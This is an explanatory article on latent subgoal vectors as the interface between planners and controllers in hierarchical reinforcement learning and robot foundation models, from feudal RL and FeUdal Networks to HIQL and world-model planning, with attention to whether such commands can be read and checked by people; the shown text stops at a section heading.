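# Latent subgoal vectors as the interface between high-level and low-level policies

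## Planners, controllers and the command between them

A latent subgoal vector is a list of numbers that one layer of an artificial agent, the planner, passes to another, the controller, to specify what to achieve next. The controller runs faster than the planner and combines the subgoal with the latest sensor readings to produce movements. Researchers have built such two-layer agents since the early 1990s, at first in mazes and simulations and recently in robots that fold laundry or clear tables. Some planners send the subgoal as a plain sentence, while others send a vector whose meaning was learned in training and never written down.

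### States, actions and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, and Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, give the standard definitions. At each tick of a clock the agent is in some *state*, which for a kitchen robot would cover the pose of its arm and the whereabouts of every dish. It takes an *action*, say a small turn of each joint. The environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, a probability for every possible action. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the expected value of

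G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards to come, and the discount γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes distant ones count for less.

Real robots have only observations (camera images and joint readings), never the full state. Many also learn without reward, by imitating recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control. The training error is then the difference between the policy's movements and the person's.

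An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, such as an image or a sentence. The space of all such lists is called the latent space. Training tends to place inputs that call for similar treatment close together in this space, so the distance between two embeddings can indicate how similar their inputs are in that respect. The individual numbers seldom correspond to a property we can name.

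Splitting an agent into a planner and a controller can make it easier to assign credit for a reward. A robot that acts fifty times a second takes nine thousand actions to clear a table in three minutes. If the only reward arrives at the end, it is very hard to work out which of those actions led to it. A planner might make only twenty decisions in the same three minutes. Klissarov and colleagues list easier credit assignment and better exploration among the benefits of hierarchy, but warn that a division that fits the task badly can slow learning or keep the agent from reaching the best behaviour.

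### The two-level loop

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes the loop in a form that covers most later systems. In this section, sₜ is the state at step t, gₜ is the command, aₜ is the action and k is the planner's interval.

1. When t is a multiple of k, the planner takes in sₜ and issues a new command gₜ.
2. At the steps in between, a fixed rule carries the old command forward, in the simplest case unchanged.
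3. At every step the controller takes in sₜ and gₜ together and outputs aₜ.

The interval between planner runs varies widely. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) queries one of its planners every 5 steps and another every 20. In *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), the planner runs again after one second, or immediately if the user speaks. Planners are usually large models and are too slow to keep up with a moving arm, so some delay is unavoidable. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that the controller can still be acting on a command that is a full interval old, plus computing and transmission time.

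The controller can still act on an old command because it observes the table itself. If somebody nudges the cup, the arm can correct course before the planner issues its next command. The drawback is that when the scene alone is enough to predict the planner's command, the controller can do the right thing without using the command. The command's redundancy is the degree to which this is possible.

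### One decision in four formats

Suppose a kitchen robot has the instruction to clear a table with a cup, a plate and a crumpled napkin on it. The planner has settled on the cup. It could pass that decision down in any of these forms:

| Format | What the planner sends |
|---|---|
| Skill name | pick(cup) |
| Sentence | "pick up the cup" |
| Target | a picture of the cup in the gripper, just above the table |
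| Learned vector | 0.13, −1.72, 0.05, … and several hundred more numbers |

When the command is a skill name, it starts one of a fixed list of behaviours that an engineer has prepared. Anyone with the list can read the command, and the prepared behaviour determines the approach, grip and speed. But the planner can only ask for skills on the list, so it cannot tell the robot to scoop up the napkin if there is no entry for scooping. According to *From LLMs to Actions* (2024), language models also struggle to string together very small skills, such as single joint angles, while very large ones limit what the robot can do. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which saves the agent a lot of learning but falls short when a door sticks.

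When commands are sentences, the planner doesn't have to choose them from a list. Hi Robot, built by Shi and colleagues, is the closest real system to the kitchen example, since one of its tasks is clearing messy tables. Its planner is a vision-language model, a language model that also takes in images. It uses the camera views and the user's request to produce short commands such as "grasp the cup". The controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot model that maps images and an instruction to actions. When the user calls out "that's not trash", the planner immediately runs again and can change the command. Because the commands are in ordinary language, anyone who speaks it can follow what the robot is doing and interrupt.

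A sentence leaves a lot open, though. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) point out in *π0.7* that "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should take hold of the handle. The controller fills in such details from its training data. For Hi Robot, that data included remote-controlled demonstrations that the team cut into labelled pieces, most of them one to three seconds long. A planner can be more specific if the controller has learned to respond to more specific language. Chen and colleagues trained VLAs on commands ranging from whole tasks down to "move left" and pixel coordinates in the camera image, then had a person play the planner. The robot completed nearly every task when the person could use any style of command. Whole-task instructions alone gave worse results than any other single style.

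To fill the gap, Ai and colleagues designed their robot model π0.7 so that it can take images of the near future, one per camera, alongside the sentence. The images come from a separate generator, trained on recordings in which the last frame of each labelled segment was the correct output. A person can look at such an image and see where the gripper ought to close on the cup. The controller still determines the path, timing and force. Gao and colleagues observe that visual and geometric targets cannot capture grip force or slippage, and a firmly held cup looks much the same in a picture as one about to drop.

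A target can also be a set of measurements. Nachum and colleagues worked with a simulated four-legged robot, and their planner asks for a change in the positions of its body and limbs. The controller's reward at each step is

r = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

that is, minus the distance between where the planner wanted the body and where it now is. In kitchen terms, suppose the command asks the gripper to move 10 cm to the right. After a step that covers 3 cm, the carry-forward rule rewrites the command as 7 cm, so the destination stays put. This command is a list of numbers, yet an engineer can read it, because each position in the list stands for a known coordinate. The controller still has to find the joint movements that get there.

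*From LLMs to Actions* introduces Latent Codes as Bridges, a system that adds a symbol meaning "act now" to a language model's vocabulary. When the model outputs that symbol, the system passes the model's internal embedding at that point through one linear layer and feeds the resulting vector to the controller. A vector is useful because some tasks, such as a dance, are hard to describe to a robot step by step, and because fine-tuning a language model to command a controller in words can damage its ability to plan. A vector also allows end-to-end training, in which the controller's error flows back into the planner and adjusts the command itself.

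On two simulated benchmarks, Latent Codes as Bridges outperformed systems that use a sentence between the planner and the controller, on tasks that needed reasoning or several steps. Some of the gain may come from joint training rather than from replacing sentences with vectors, because researchers fine-tuned the language model in the closest rival on text alone before connecting it to the controller.

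Only the controller can read a learned vector, and only in the sense that its actions depend on it. It is also unclear from the outside how much the vector leaves to the controller. The vector might specify the grip and the speed, mean only "cup", or repeat what the controller's own camera already shows. Latent Codes as Bridges partly guards against this with a training term that pulls the vector towards the embedding of a text description of the goal. A vector interface can work without this term, and Helix, Figure's system for humanoid robots, also uses a learned vector.

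### Feudal reinforcement learning

The idea that a controller can act on a command without understanding it goes back at least to Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), which modelled its agent on a feudal estate. Managers set tasks for sub-managers, who set tasks for their own sub-managers, and only the lowest level acts on the environment. Each manager specifies what to achieve and leaves the level below to work out how.

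They tested this on a grid maze. One manager controlled the whole grid, four more controlled a quarter each, and so on down to single squares. At the middle levels, each command was one of five symbols: the four compass directions, meaning "move to the neighbouring region", and an asterisk, meaning "search for the goal within the current region".

The structure depends on two rules. Under *reward hiding*, a sub-manager is rewarded only for carrying out its command, even if the command was a bad one. It gets nothing if it fails at the command but happens to produce the outcome its manager wanted. For example, a kitchen controller told to pick up a cup would earn no reward for sweeping it off the table, even though that also makes the table clearer. Although this rule withholds reward for some useful outcomes, it lets the lower levels become competent before the upper levels have learned where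 the goal is. *Information hiding* limits what each level has to deal with. Managers work with a coarse picture of the maze, and sub-managers have no access to the task their manager received from above.

In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal agent started out slower than an ordinary learner because many of its early moves did not carry out any command. Later it learned the way to the goal much faster than the ordinary learner, and the same pattern appeared after the goal moved. Dayan and Hinton had done little to tune either system and advised care in interpreting the learning curves.

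The account of meaning in "Feudal Reinforcement Learning" has remained relevant longer than the paper's maze task. In that account, sub-managers need not understand their commands at first, and after learning, a command's meaning to a sub-manager is just how it influences the sub-manager's choices. This hardly matters for "north", since a person can read the symbol and check whether the agent went north. FeUdal Networks, a 2017 successor, replaced the compass directions with learned vectors, so people have to interpret a command largely by its influence on behaviour.

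### Readable, checkable, followed

Whether to trust a command depends on three separate questions: whether a person can read it, whether it refers to something that observation can confirm, and whether the controller acts on it. An understandable command satisfies only the first, so it isn't necessarily trustworthy.

Hierarchy is attractive for oversight because its commands can be readable. Klissarov and colleagues contrast forces at a robot's joints, which mean little to an observer, with steps such as "reach the stairs", which a person can follow and correct. But a readable command may still be hard to check. Gao and colleagues give the example of washing a cup. The robot can complete every scrubbing motion and still leave the cup dirty, so "washed" needs its own observable test. Other commands can be checked even though nobody can read them, such as a subgoal vector defined as the embedding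 of a future camera image. The system can embed the image that arrives and measure the distance between the two embeddings. A grounded subgoal is a vector that training ties in this way to a verifiable state or change of state.

A controller may fail to carry out a command even when the command is in plain language. Chen and colleagues describe a planner that correctly detects that the robot has mistaken a mushroom for a hammer. Because the planner is restricted to simple subtask sentences, it can only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot makes the same mistake again. Some VLAs write out a plan before they move, but according to *Do What You Say* (2025), their actions can follow a different subgoal from the one in the plan, because ordinary imitation training does not explicitly optimise for agreement between the two.

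*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an experiment in a set of simulated scenes, each with its own usual task. Researchers replaced the robot's instruction with one that named a different object in view. The robot performed the scene's usual task in 97 to 100% of episodes and the instructed task in 0 to 1%. Its success rate was just as high when the instruction was gibberish. Every command was a single sentence, with no planner behind it. A supervisor who read the sentence and watched the robot succeed under normal conditions would have had no reason to suspect that the words had no effect.

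## How reinforcement learning gives a subgoal vector its meaning

In Dayan and Hinton's maze, a person defined "north" before training began. A learned subgoal vector starts with no meaning, because the untrained planner's outputs and the untrained controller's reactions to them are both more or less random. Its meaning has to come from the training signal. For a grounded subgoal, that signal comes from what later happens in the environment, while in end-to-end training it comes from the controller's errors.

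### FeUdal Networks

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the feudal estate out of neural networks and trained it on Atari video games and 3D mazes. They call the planner the Manager and the controller the Worker. At each step the agent does the following:

1. A shared image network turns the current frame into a list of features.
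2. The planner computes its own latent state sₜ from those features. This is a learned summary of the situation, and its numbers correspond to no known coordinates.
3. A recurrent network (one with a memory) takes in sₜ and outputs a goal. The planner divides the goal by its length, so gₜ always has length 1 and only its direction carries information.
4. The system adds up the most recent goals, covering about c steps (c was 10), and multiplies the sum by a learned projection matrix. The result is a short vector wₜ of 16 numbers.
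5. The controller's own recurrent network outputs a table with one row of 16 numbers for each available action. Multiplying the table by wₜ gives every action a score, and the higher an action's score, the more probable it is.

The goal stands for a direction in which the latent state should move over the next c steps. To measure whether it did, the system uses the cosine of the angle between the state change d and the goal g:

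cos(d, g) = (d · g) / (‖d‖ ‖g‖)

Here d · g is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖d‖ is the length of d. The cosine is 1 when d and g point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the latent state had only two numbers and changed by (3, 4), a vector of length 5. The cosine would be 3/5 = 0.6 for the goal (1, 0) and (1.8 + 3.2)/5 = 1 for the goal (0.6, 0.8). A smaller change of (0.3, 0.4) would give the same two results, because the cosine doesn't depend on the length of d.

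The planner learns by the update

∇gₜ = Aₜ ∇cos(sₜ₊c − sₜ, gₜ)

where ∇ is the change in the planner's weights that raises the cosine fastest. Aₜ, the advantage, is the return that followed minus the return the planner had predicted. If things went better than predicted, the update turns the goal towards the direction in which the state really moved. If they went worse, it turns the goal away. In the example, take the goal (1, 0), an advantage of 2 and a step size of 0.1, and adjust the goal directly for simplicity. The goal becomes roughly (0.99, 0.16), and its cosine with the state change rises from 0.60 to 0.72.

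The controller's actions appear nowhere in this update. The planner learns which movements of the state tend to pay off and leaves it to the controller to produce them. Vezhnevets and colleagues show that the update is the mathematically correct one if the controller's movements scatter around the commanded direction in a particular bell-shaped pattern. In other words, it assumes a controller that broadly does as it is told. To bring that about, they give the controller an intrinsic reward, one that the agent computes for itself:

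rₜ = (1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), summed over i = 1 to c

At every step this looks back over the last c goals and averages how well the movement since each one agreed with it.

The subgoals are directions rather than destinations because a controller can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction is also useful in many places. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, "swim up for air" makes sense almost anywhere on the screen. A variant with absolute destinations scored clearly worse. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) has since applied directional subgoals outside control, in a model that solves abstract puzzles. The gains were modest, and whether the subgoals worked at all depended on how long each one stayed active.

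The projection in step 4 multiplies its input by a matrix but doesn't add a constant, called a bias, as most neural network layers do. With a bias, training could shrink the matrix to zero and keep the constant, and the controller would receive the same wₜ whatever the goal was. The only constant this projection can output is zero, which gives every action the same score and makes the agent act at random. Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that the goal always influences the final policy.

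That guarantee is limited. If all the planner's goals share a component, the projection can pick out that component and produce a nearly constant output. The projection also maps a much longer vector to 16 numbers, so many different goals produce the same wₜ. And the guarantee only requires that the goal influence the controller, so a controller that always moved in the opposite direction to its goal would satisfy it.

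### What happens when the controller's error trains the goal

Vezhnevets and colleagues decided against the obvious way to train such a network, which is end to end, with the controller's gradients flowing back into the goal. They warn that this would deprive the goals of "any semantic meaning, making them just internal latent variables of the model". End-to-end training never compares the goal with a change of state. If a high first number in the goal vector makes the controller press "fire", and firing leads to reward, then a high first number will come to mean "fire". The first number could equally come to mean nothing on its own and affect the controller only in combination with forty others.

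A similar failure had already occurred with options, which are ready-made behaviours that a planner switches between. Vezhnevets and colleagues report that when options are learned end to end, the planner tends either to use one option for the whole task or to change option at every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still lists a related problem, options that behave almost identically, as a standard pitfall. One remedy it gives is a penalty for switching too often.

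To test their choice, Vezhnevets and colleagues built the variant they had warned about. It had the same architecture, but the controller's gradients trained the goals and there was no intrinsic reward. It learned to some degree but scored significantly worse than the full system. Because the variant changes both the gradients and the reward, the comparison can't separate their effects. It also measures only game scores, so it doesn't test the claim that the goals lose their meaning. That claim rests on the argument about the training signal, which is a good argument.

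Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence about what the goals mean. They took agents trained to repeat every action four times, rescaled the timing constants, and continued training without the repeats. These agents did better than agents trained from scratch. This is consistent with goals that describe changes in the game rather than particular button presses, although the controller's weights were also transferred and may explain some of the improvement. The paper's images of the game frames that best match a goal are also consistent with goals that describe changes in the game.

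The full system scored well where rewards come late. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, it reached up to 2,600 points, while a network without a hierarchy stayed at 400 for most of its training. The network without a hierarchy did better on Seaquest and Breakout. The curves average the best five of a hundred runs for each method, so they indicate what a well-tuned agent can do.

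FeUdal Networks also relax Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding. The controller maximises R + αRᴵ, where R is the game's own return, Rᴵ is the return from the intrinsic reward and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The controller can therefore gain by departing from the goal. With α = 0.5, a move that follows the goal perfectly but scores no points earns a combined reward of 0.5. A move with a cosine of only 0.2 that scores one point earns 1.1, so the controller will learn to choose it instead.

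Vezhnevets and colleagues tested a purely feudal version, which removed the outside reward from the controller. It beat their other altered versions but fell short of the full one. When they varied α, higher values went with higher scores on Gravitar and Amidar, but on other games the best value could be lower. Tuning α for score therefore may not produce the controller that follows its subgoals most closely.

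### Why an end-to-end vector has no fixed coordinates

Suppose the planner sends z = (2, 1), and the controller's first layer multiplies it by the matrix

W = [1 2; 3 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The result is (1×2 + 2×1, 3×2 + 0×1) = (4, 6), and the rest of the controller works from those two numbers. Now take any matrix M that has an inverse, for example

M = [1 1; 0 1], with inverse M⁻¹ = [1 −1; 0 1]

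Suppose we change the planner's last layer so that it sends Mz = (3, 1) instead of z = (2, 1), and change the controller's first layer from W to WM⁻¹ = [1 1; 3 −3]. The controller still computes (1×3 + 1×1, 3×3 − 3×1) = (4, 6). The result is unchanged for every command the planner could send, because WM⁻¹Mz = Wz. The robot therefore moves identically in every situation, even though every recorded command may be different.

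Mathematicians call such a change a symmetry of the network's parameters. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines the strictest kind as a transformation of the weights that leaves the output unchanged for every input. *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) states that in networks without nonlinear steps, any invertible matrix between two layers defines such a symmetry. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes that a quantity that changes under such a transformation is a property of one particular set of weights, not of the function the network has learned. Each number in an end-to-end subgoal vector is such a quantity.

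Similarities between vectors are also unreliable. The commands (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying them by M gives (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. An analyst who grouped commands by similarity could find two unrelated commands in one copy of the robot and two closely related ones in the other, although the copies behave identically. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that a single function can have many parameterisations, each with its own hidden activations and its own pattern of similarities.

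This freedom is sometimes smaller. My 2-by-2 example wouldn't hold if the planner applied a nonlinear step to the vector before outputting it.

The ReLU, a common nonlinear step, sets negative numbers to zero. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains that with a ReLU, training can still put the numbers in any order and multiply each by any positive factor, but it can't mix them freely.

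Training methods can also favour some coordinates over others. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on the inner workings of language models, describes how to change all of a transformer's matrices together so that it computes the same function in completely different coordinates. Yet a few coordinates in trained transformers consistently hold extreme values. Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. A favoured coordinate may be easier to find, but we would still have to work out what it represents.

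Grounding gives a subgoal vector a reference. Anyone who has the network that computes the latent state can measure how the state changed and compare that change with the goal, in whatever coordinates that copy of the network uses. An end-to-end vector has no comparable reference. But even with grounding, the coordinates have no labels. Rotating FeUdal Networks' latent states and goals together would leave every cosine, and so every intrinsic reward, unchanged. Readable coordinates need a person to choose them, as in the four-legged robot whose planner specified changes in body position. *S3* (2026) still uses subgoals of that kind.

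### Comparing vectors across retrained versions

When a company retrains a robot from a new random starting point, the individual numbers in the old and new commands may not correspond. A note that "the seventh number rises before the arm reaches left", or an alarm set to go off at a certain value, may be useless for the new version. Light fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so it may leave the coordinates roughly where they were, but the robot's behaviour doesn't guarantee this.

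Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) measured how incompatible separate training runs can be in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*. Their agents drive a simulated car, using an encoder that turns camera frames into a vector and a controller that turns the vector into steering and braking. This vector is the same sort of learned interface as a subgoal vector, though it describes what the agent sees rather than giving a planner's command. Connecting an encoder to a controller from another run gave an average score of 175, even when both were trained on tracks with the same green background.

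They then collected pairs of matching frames, encoded them with both encoders, and estimated the matrix and offset that best map one set of vectors to the other. With this mapping in between, the same combination scored 822. Across different background colours, the average cosine between vectors for matching frames rose from 0.23–0.30 without the mapping to 0.92–0.99 with it. So the runs had learned much the same information but stored it in different coordinates.

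This is encouraging for comparing versions, but it requires access to both encoders and a set of situations known to correspond. The translation can also be too rough. In a moon-landing game, it raised the score from −413 to 19, while agents trained as a whole reached 221. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that a slight misalignment is enough to cause a crash.

### How much a goal space can lose

Even a grounded vector can only express what its latent space has room for. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much reward an agent can lose because of this. An encoder f turns each state into a short vector. Every c steps the planner picks a goal g in that space, and Ψ(s, g) stands for the behaviour the controller then carries out from state s. They define the sub-optimality of this arrangement as

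SubOpt(Ψ) = sup over s of [V*(s) − V*ₕᵢₑᵣ(s)]

V*(s) is the expected return, from state s, of the best agent that can choose any c-step behaviour directly. V*ₕᵢₑᵣ(s) is the expected return of the best agent whose planner can only act by choosing goals from the goal space. "Sup" takes the largest gap between the two over all starting states. The definition assumes the best possible planner in both cases, so the interface causes any gap.

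The simplest version of their bound covers c = 1, where the planner sends a new goal at every step. Suppose that for every state s and action a there is some goal h(s, a) for which

D(P(s′ | s, a), P(s′ | s, Ψ(s, h(s, a)))) ≤ ε

Then

SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ [2γ / (1 − γ)²] · Rₘₐₓ · ε

P(s′ | s, a) gives the probabilities of the next state after action a. The second P gives them after the controller receives the goal h(s, a) and acts on it. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. So ε is the worst mismatch between the outcome of an action and the closest outcome the planner can produce by sending a goal. Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward, ignoring sign, and γ is the discount. The fraction grows quickly as γ approaches 1, because a small error now leads to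 different states later and the differences add up.

With γ = 0.9, Rₘₐₓ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the fraction is 180 and the loss is at most 1.8, on a scale where returns run from −10 to 10. With γ = 0.99, the fraction is 19,800 and the bound is 198. Returns then run from −100 to 100, so the loss could not exceed 200 anyway, and the bound barely restricts it. Longer intervals tighten the bound if ε stays the same. For c = 10, the general version of the theorem lowers the constant to about 2,070 and the bound to about 21. But ε then has to cover every possible ten-step behaviour, so it is much harder to keep small.

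The bound is useful in practice because it suggests how to train the encoder. Nachum and colleagues train a second network to predict a goal vector from a state and the next c actions in stored experience. Training moves this vector closer to the embeddings of the states that followed and further from those of randomly drawn states. The theorem's guarantee doesn't strictly carry over to the trained agent, because training averages over stored experience while the theorem needs the worst case.

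Even so, the method worked well in simulation. A four-legged robot walked through a U-shaped corridor with only a coarse top-down image to show its position, and the learned two-number embedding closely traced its real path. Outside the simplest tasks, this was the only learned representation that performed nearly as well as giving the agent its true x and y coordinates. Most of the alternatives, including an end-to-end one, made no progress.

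Nachum and colleagues call end-to-end representations "under-defined" because some subtasks cannot be expressed as goals in them. They count FeUdal Networks among the end-to-end methods, even though it is designed to keep the controller's gradients out of the goal. FeUdal Networks grounds each goal in the latent state space, but that space is learned along with the rest of the agent, and no separate objective determines what information it should keep. A goal can therefore be a valid direction in the space even if the space omits information that some subtasks need.

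### HIQL and the value function as a source of goals

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) gets its goal space from a value function, a network that estimates how far a state is from a goal. The agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. It receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, so the value is roughly minus the number of steps remaining. The network first passes the goal g through an encoder f, then estimates the value of state s as V(s, f(g)).

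The system first trains the value function, then uses it to learn both policies. The planner learns to output f(sₜ₊ₖ), the embedding of a state k steps ahead that brings the agent closer to the final goal. The controller takes this vector as input and learns the actions that lead to that state. Each subgoal vector is grounded because it is a prediction of a future state's embedding.

The hierarchy helps because value estimates for distant goals are noisy. When the goal is 100 steps away, one step left or right barely changes the true value, and the noise can easily exceed that difference. Park and colleagues analyse this for an agent on a line whose estimation noise grows with distance. With 10% noise and a goal 100 steps away, their formula implies that an agent without a hierarchy steps the wrong way about 44% of the time. With subgoals ten steps ahead, the error rate is at most 16%.

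In a deterministic environment, if f(g) keeps enough information to compute the best possible value function, it provably also keeps enough to choose the best actions. In tests on vector-based tasks, replacing full-state subgoals with latent ones gave mixed results. In a simulated kitchen, it raised the score from 46 to 65 on one dataset and from 37 to 68 on another. In the largest maze, it made no difference on one dataset and lowered the score from 56 to 39 on the other.

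Park and colleagues got better results when they gave the encoder the current state as well as the goal. The same target can then have a different vector depending on where the robot is when the planner selects it, so a dictionary for reading the vectors would need an entry for each target from every starting point.

Training can also be partly grounded and partly end-to-end. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a hierarchy like HIQL's and notes that the planner's and controller's errors can also train the encoder. It does this for maze tasks, where performance improves slightly. The architecture stays the same, and the vector is still the embedding of a future state, so one can still check it, but the controller's needs now influence which features of that state the embedding keeps.

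### Goal spaces that move during training

HIQL finishes training its value function before it trains the policies. Many agents instead learn the goal space and the policies together, so the meaning of a vector can change while the planner is still learning to use it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning* why this destabilizes both levels. The planner's actions are points in the goal space, so when the space shifts, the same action leads to a different outcome. The controller's reward is a distance in that space, so the same behaviour may go from earning a high reward to earning a low one.

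*Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated robot that starts at one end of a U-shaped corridor. Its encoder learns to place consecutive states close together and states c steps apart at least a set distance from each other. After 250,000 training steps, the correct subgoal from the start lay upwards in the latent space. After 650,000 steps, it lay to the right, although the maze and the starting position hadn't changed.

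A penalty for moving embeddings that already satisfy the training objective well, in practice the best 30%, made the space more stable. Embeddings of newly discovered places could still move. With the penalty, the region around the start hardly shifted after the first 250,000 steps. The penalty made the most difference when the robot had to work from images.

Wang and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' method on harder tasks, with random noise in the robot's position and start and goal locations that varied during training. They found that it still produced shifting embeddings and subgoals the robot could not reach. Their own method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents a range of plausible encoders and lets information from distant states shape each embedding. In the hardest task they illustrate, the method's latent space stabilized after about five million steps.

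The meaning of a command can change during training even when its coordinates stay fixed. Early on, "10 cm to the right" may produce a stumble, and later a clean step. The planner then learns from old recordings that no longer show what the command does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the agent with readable body-position goals handles this by relabelling, which replaces the command in an old recording with one that better fits what the controller did.

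An interpretation of the vectors applies only to the moment in training when it was made. If the robot keeps learning after deployment, its overseers have to repeat the analysis or freeze the encoder.

### Subgoals in a latent world model

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from a team at Meta and several universities, removes the learned controller altogether. Its robot arm works with two world models, networks that predict what will happen next. Both make their predictions in the same latent space. One predicts the result of a single small movement, and the other jumps ahead over a longer stretch. The arm receives one photograph of the finished task, and then:

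1. An encoder turns the current camera image and the goal photograph into vectors.
2. The planner searches for a sequence of large steps that, according to the long-range model, ends as close as possible to the goal vector. Closeness here is the sum of the absolute differences between matching numbers.
3. The first state that the long-range model predicts along this route becomes the subgoal vector.
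4. A second search uses the short-range model to find small movements that bring the predicted state as close as possible to the subgoal.
5. The arm carries out the start of that plan, and the whole process repeats with a new image.

At each round, the lower level searches explicitly for movements that match the subgoal instead of relying on learned behavior. A failure to reach the subgoal therefore points to a bad prediction or an unsuccessful search. A learned controller could also fail because it had learned to favor other movements.

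The arm moved a cup to the right place in 70% of trials and a box in 60%. The short-range model alone failed at both tasks, because picking up an object first requires moving away from the state shown in the final picture. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the hierarchy raised the success rate over the longest distance from 17% to 61%.

The same system also contains vectors without grounding. The planner's "large steps" are latent macro-actions, which an encoder learns to compute from sequences of small movements. In the arm experiments, each macro-action is a list of four numbers. The prediction error of the long-range model trains the encoder, and nothing ties the four numbers to centimetres or degrees. The researchers could not tell in advance what range of values made sense, so they used statistics from training to set limits for the search. The subgoals are easier to handle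 because each one predicts the embedding of an image. A decoder can turn them into pictures for people, but the planner does not use it.

### When different states share a vector

Many of the arm's failures were near misses or came from errors in judging depth. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* suggests that coarse subgoals can lose details needed for precise movement. This is a general problem with latent goals. If two states have the same embedding, f(s₁) = f(s₂), every goal is equally far from both, so the controller earns the same reward in either state. A supervisor who sees only the vector cannot tell which state the planner was aiming for.

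If a kitchen robot's encoder keeps only the position of the gripper, then "gripper above the table, holding the cup" and "gripper above the table, cup on the floor" share a vector. Both scenes can match the subgoal exactly, so a check that compares embeddings will pass both. A better decoder can't recover where the cup is, because the vector doesn't contain that information. It can only fill in the more common of the two scenes.

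An encoder's training determines what information it discards. Nachum and colleagues gave their four-legged robot a block to push through a maze, then altered the recorded positions to see which ones affected the embedding. For most of the episode, the embedding changed far more with the block's position than with the robot's. That makes sense for a task that rewards moving the block, but such an embedding would be a poor way for a supervisor to tell whether the robot was about to collide with a person.

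Sub-optimality can be low even with this kind of merging. The bound requires that, from any given state, the planner can bring about every outcome that matters. If the robot could never choose between two outcomes from the same state, they can share a vector without increasing the sub-optimality, because the current state determines which one occurs. The same vector might lead to a cup on the shelf in one kitchen and a plate in the sink in another. To interpret the vector, a supervisor also needs the robot's current observation.

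HIQL's condition is stricter. If its value function were exact, no two goals could share a vector. The value is 0 when the agent is at its goal and negative anywhere else, so if two goals shared a vector, the value at either one would have to be both 0 and negative. A trained value function is only approximate, though. When two camera images differ only in a small detail, such as a hairline crack in the cup, and take almost the same number of steps to reach, giving them the same vector adds very little training error, so training does little to separate them.

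## Latent commands in robot foundation models

The agents in the previous section learned to plan from scratch, without language. Robot foundation models are large networks that learn many tasks from robot recordings. Their planner is usually a pretrained vision-language model that can produce the sentence "pick up the cup", and controllers that accept such sentences already exist. Some designers still have the planner send the controller a vector instead of a sentence.

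### Why designers give up the sentence

Words leave out much of how to move, whether the task is dancing or opening a fridge door. Ai and colleagues, who also mention the look of a neatly folded T-shirt, address this by adding a picture to the sentence. The difficulty of describing movements is therefore a reason to send more than a sentence, but it doesn't determine what else to send.

Using a sentence as the command also interrupts the training signal. Suppose the gripper closes 2 cm to the left of the cup's handle. If the command is a vector, backpropagation can compute which way to change each of the planner's weights to reduce that error. If the command is a sentence, the planner chooses each word from a fixed vocabulary, and a tiny change to the weights almost always leaves the choice the same. The error stays at 2 cm, so there is no gradient to show how the planner should change. Engineers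 can work around this, for example by sampling many sentences and reinforcing those that led to good movements, but that usually takes many more trials.

*From LLMs to Actions* describes sentence interfaces as still open to end-to-end fine-tuning, despite the risk to the language model's planning. Some designers choose to block the training signal. In π0.7, the component that produces movements can draw on all of the language model's internal activations, but Ai and colleagues stop its gradients from flowing back. They instead train the language model to predict movements as discrete tokens (the word-like units it processes), which they consider more stable.

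Generating text is also slow, because a language model needs a pass through the whole network for every token, whereas it can produce a vector in a single pass. *OPENHELIX* (Cui, Ding et al., 2025), a survey of two-level robots that includes new experiments, cites speeds for RT-2, an early VLA. Its largest version made 1 to 3 decisions per second and a smaller one about 5, while traditional lightweight controllers make around 50. This gap explains why designers separate the planner from the controller, but it doesn't by itself favour a vector, since the controller can keep following the last sentence while the planner writes the next. The time saving also disappears if the planner writes out its reasoning before producing the vector. Fast-ThinkAct, a later system, compresses the written reasoning into vectors as well.

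### Latent Codes as Bridges, step by step

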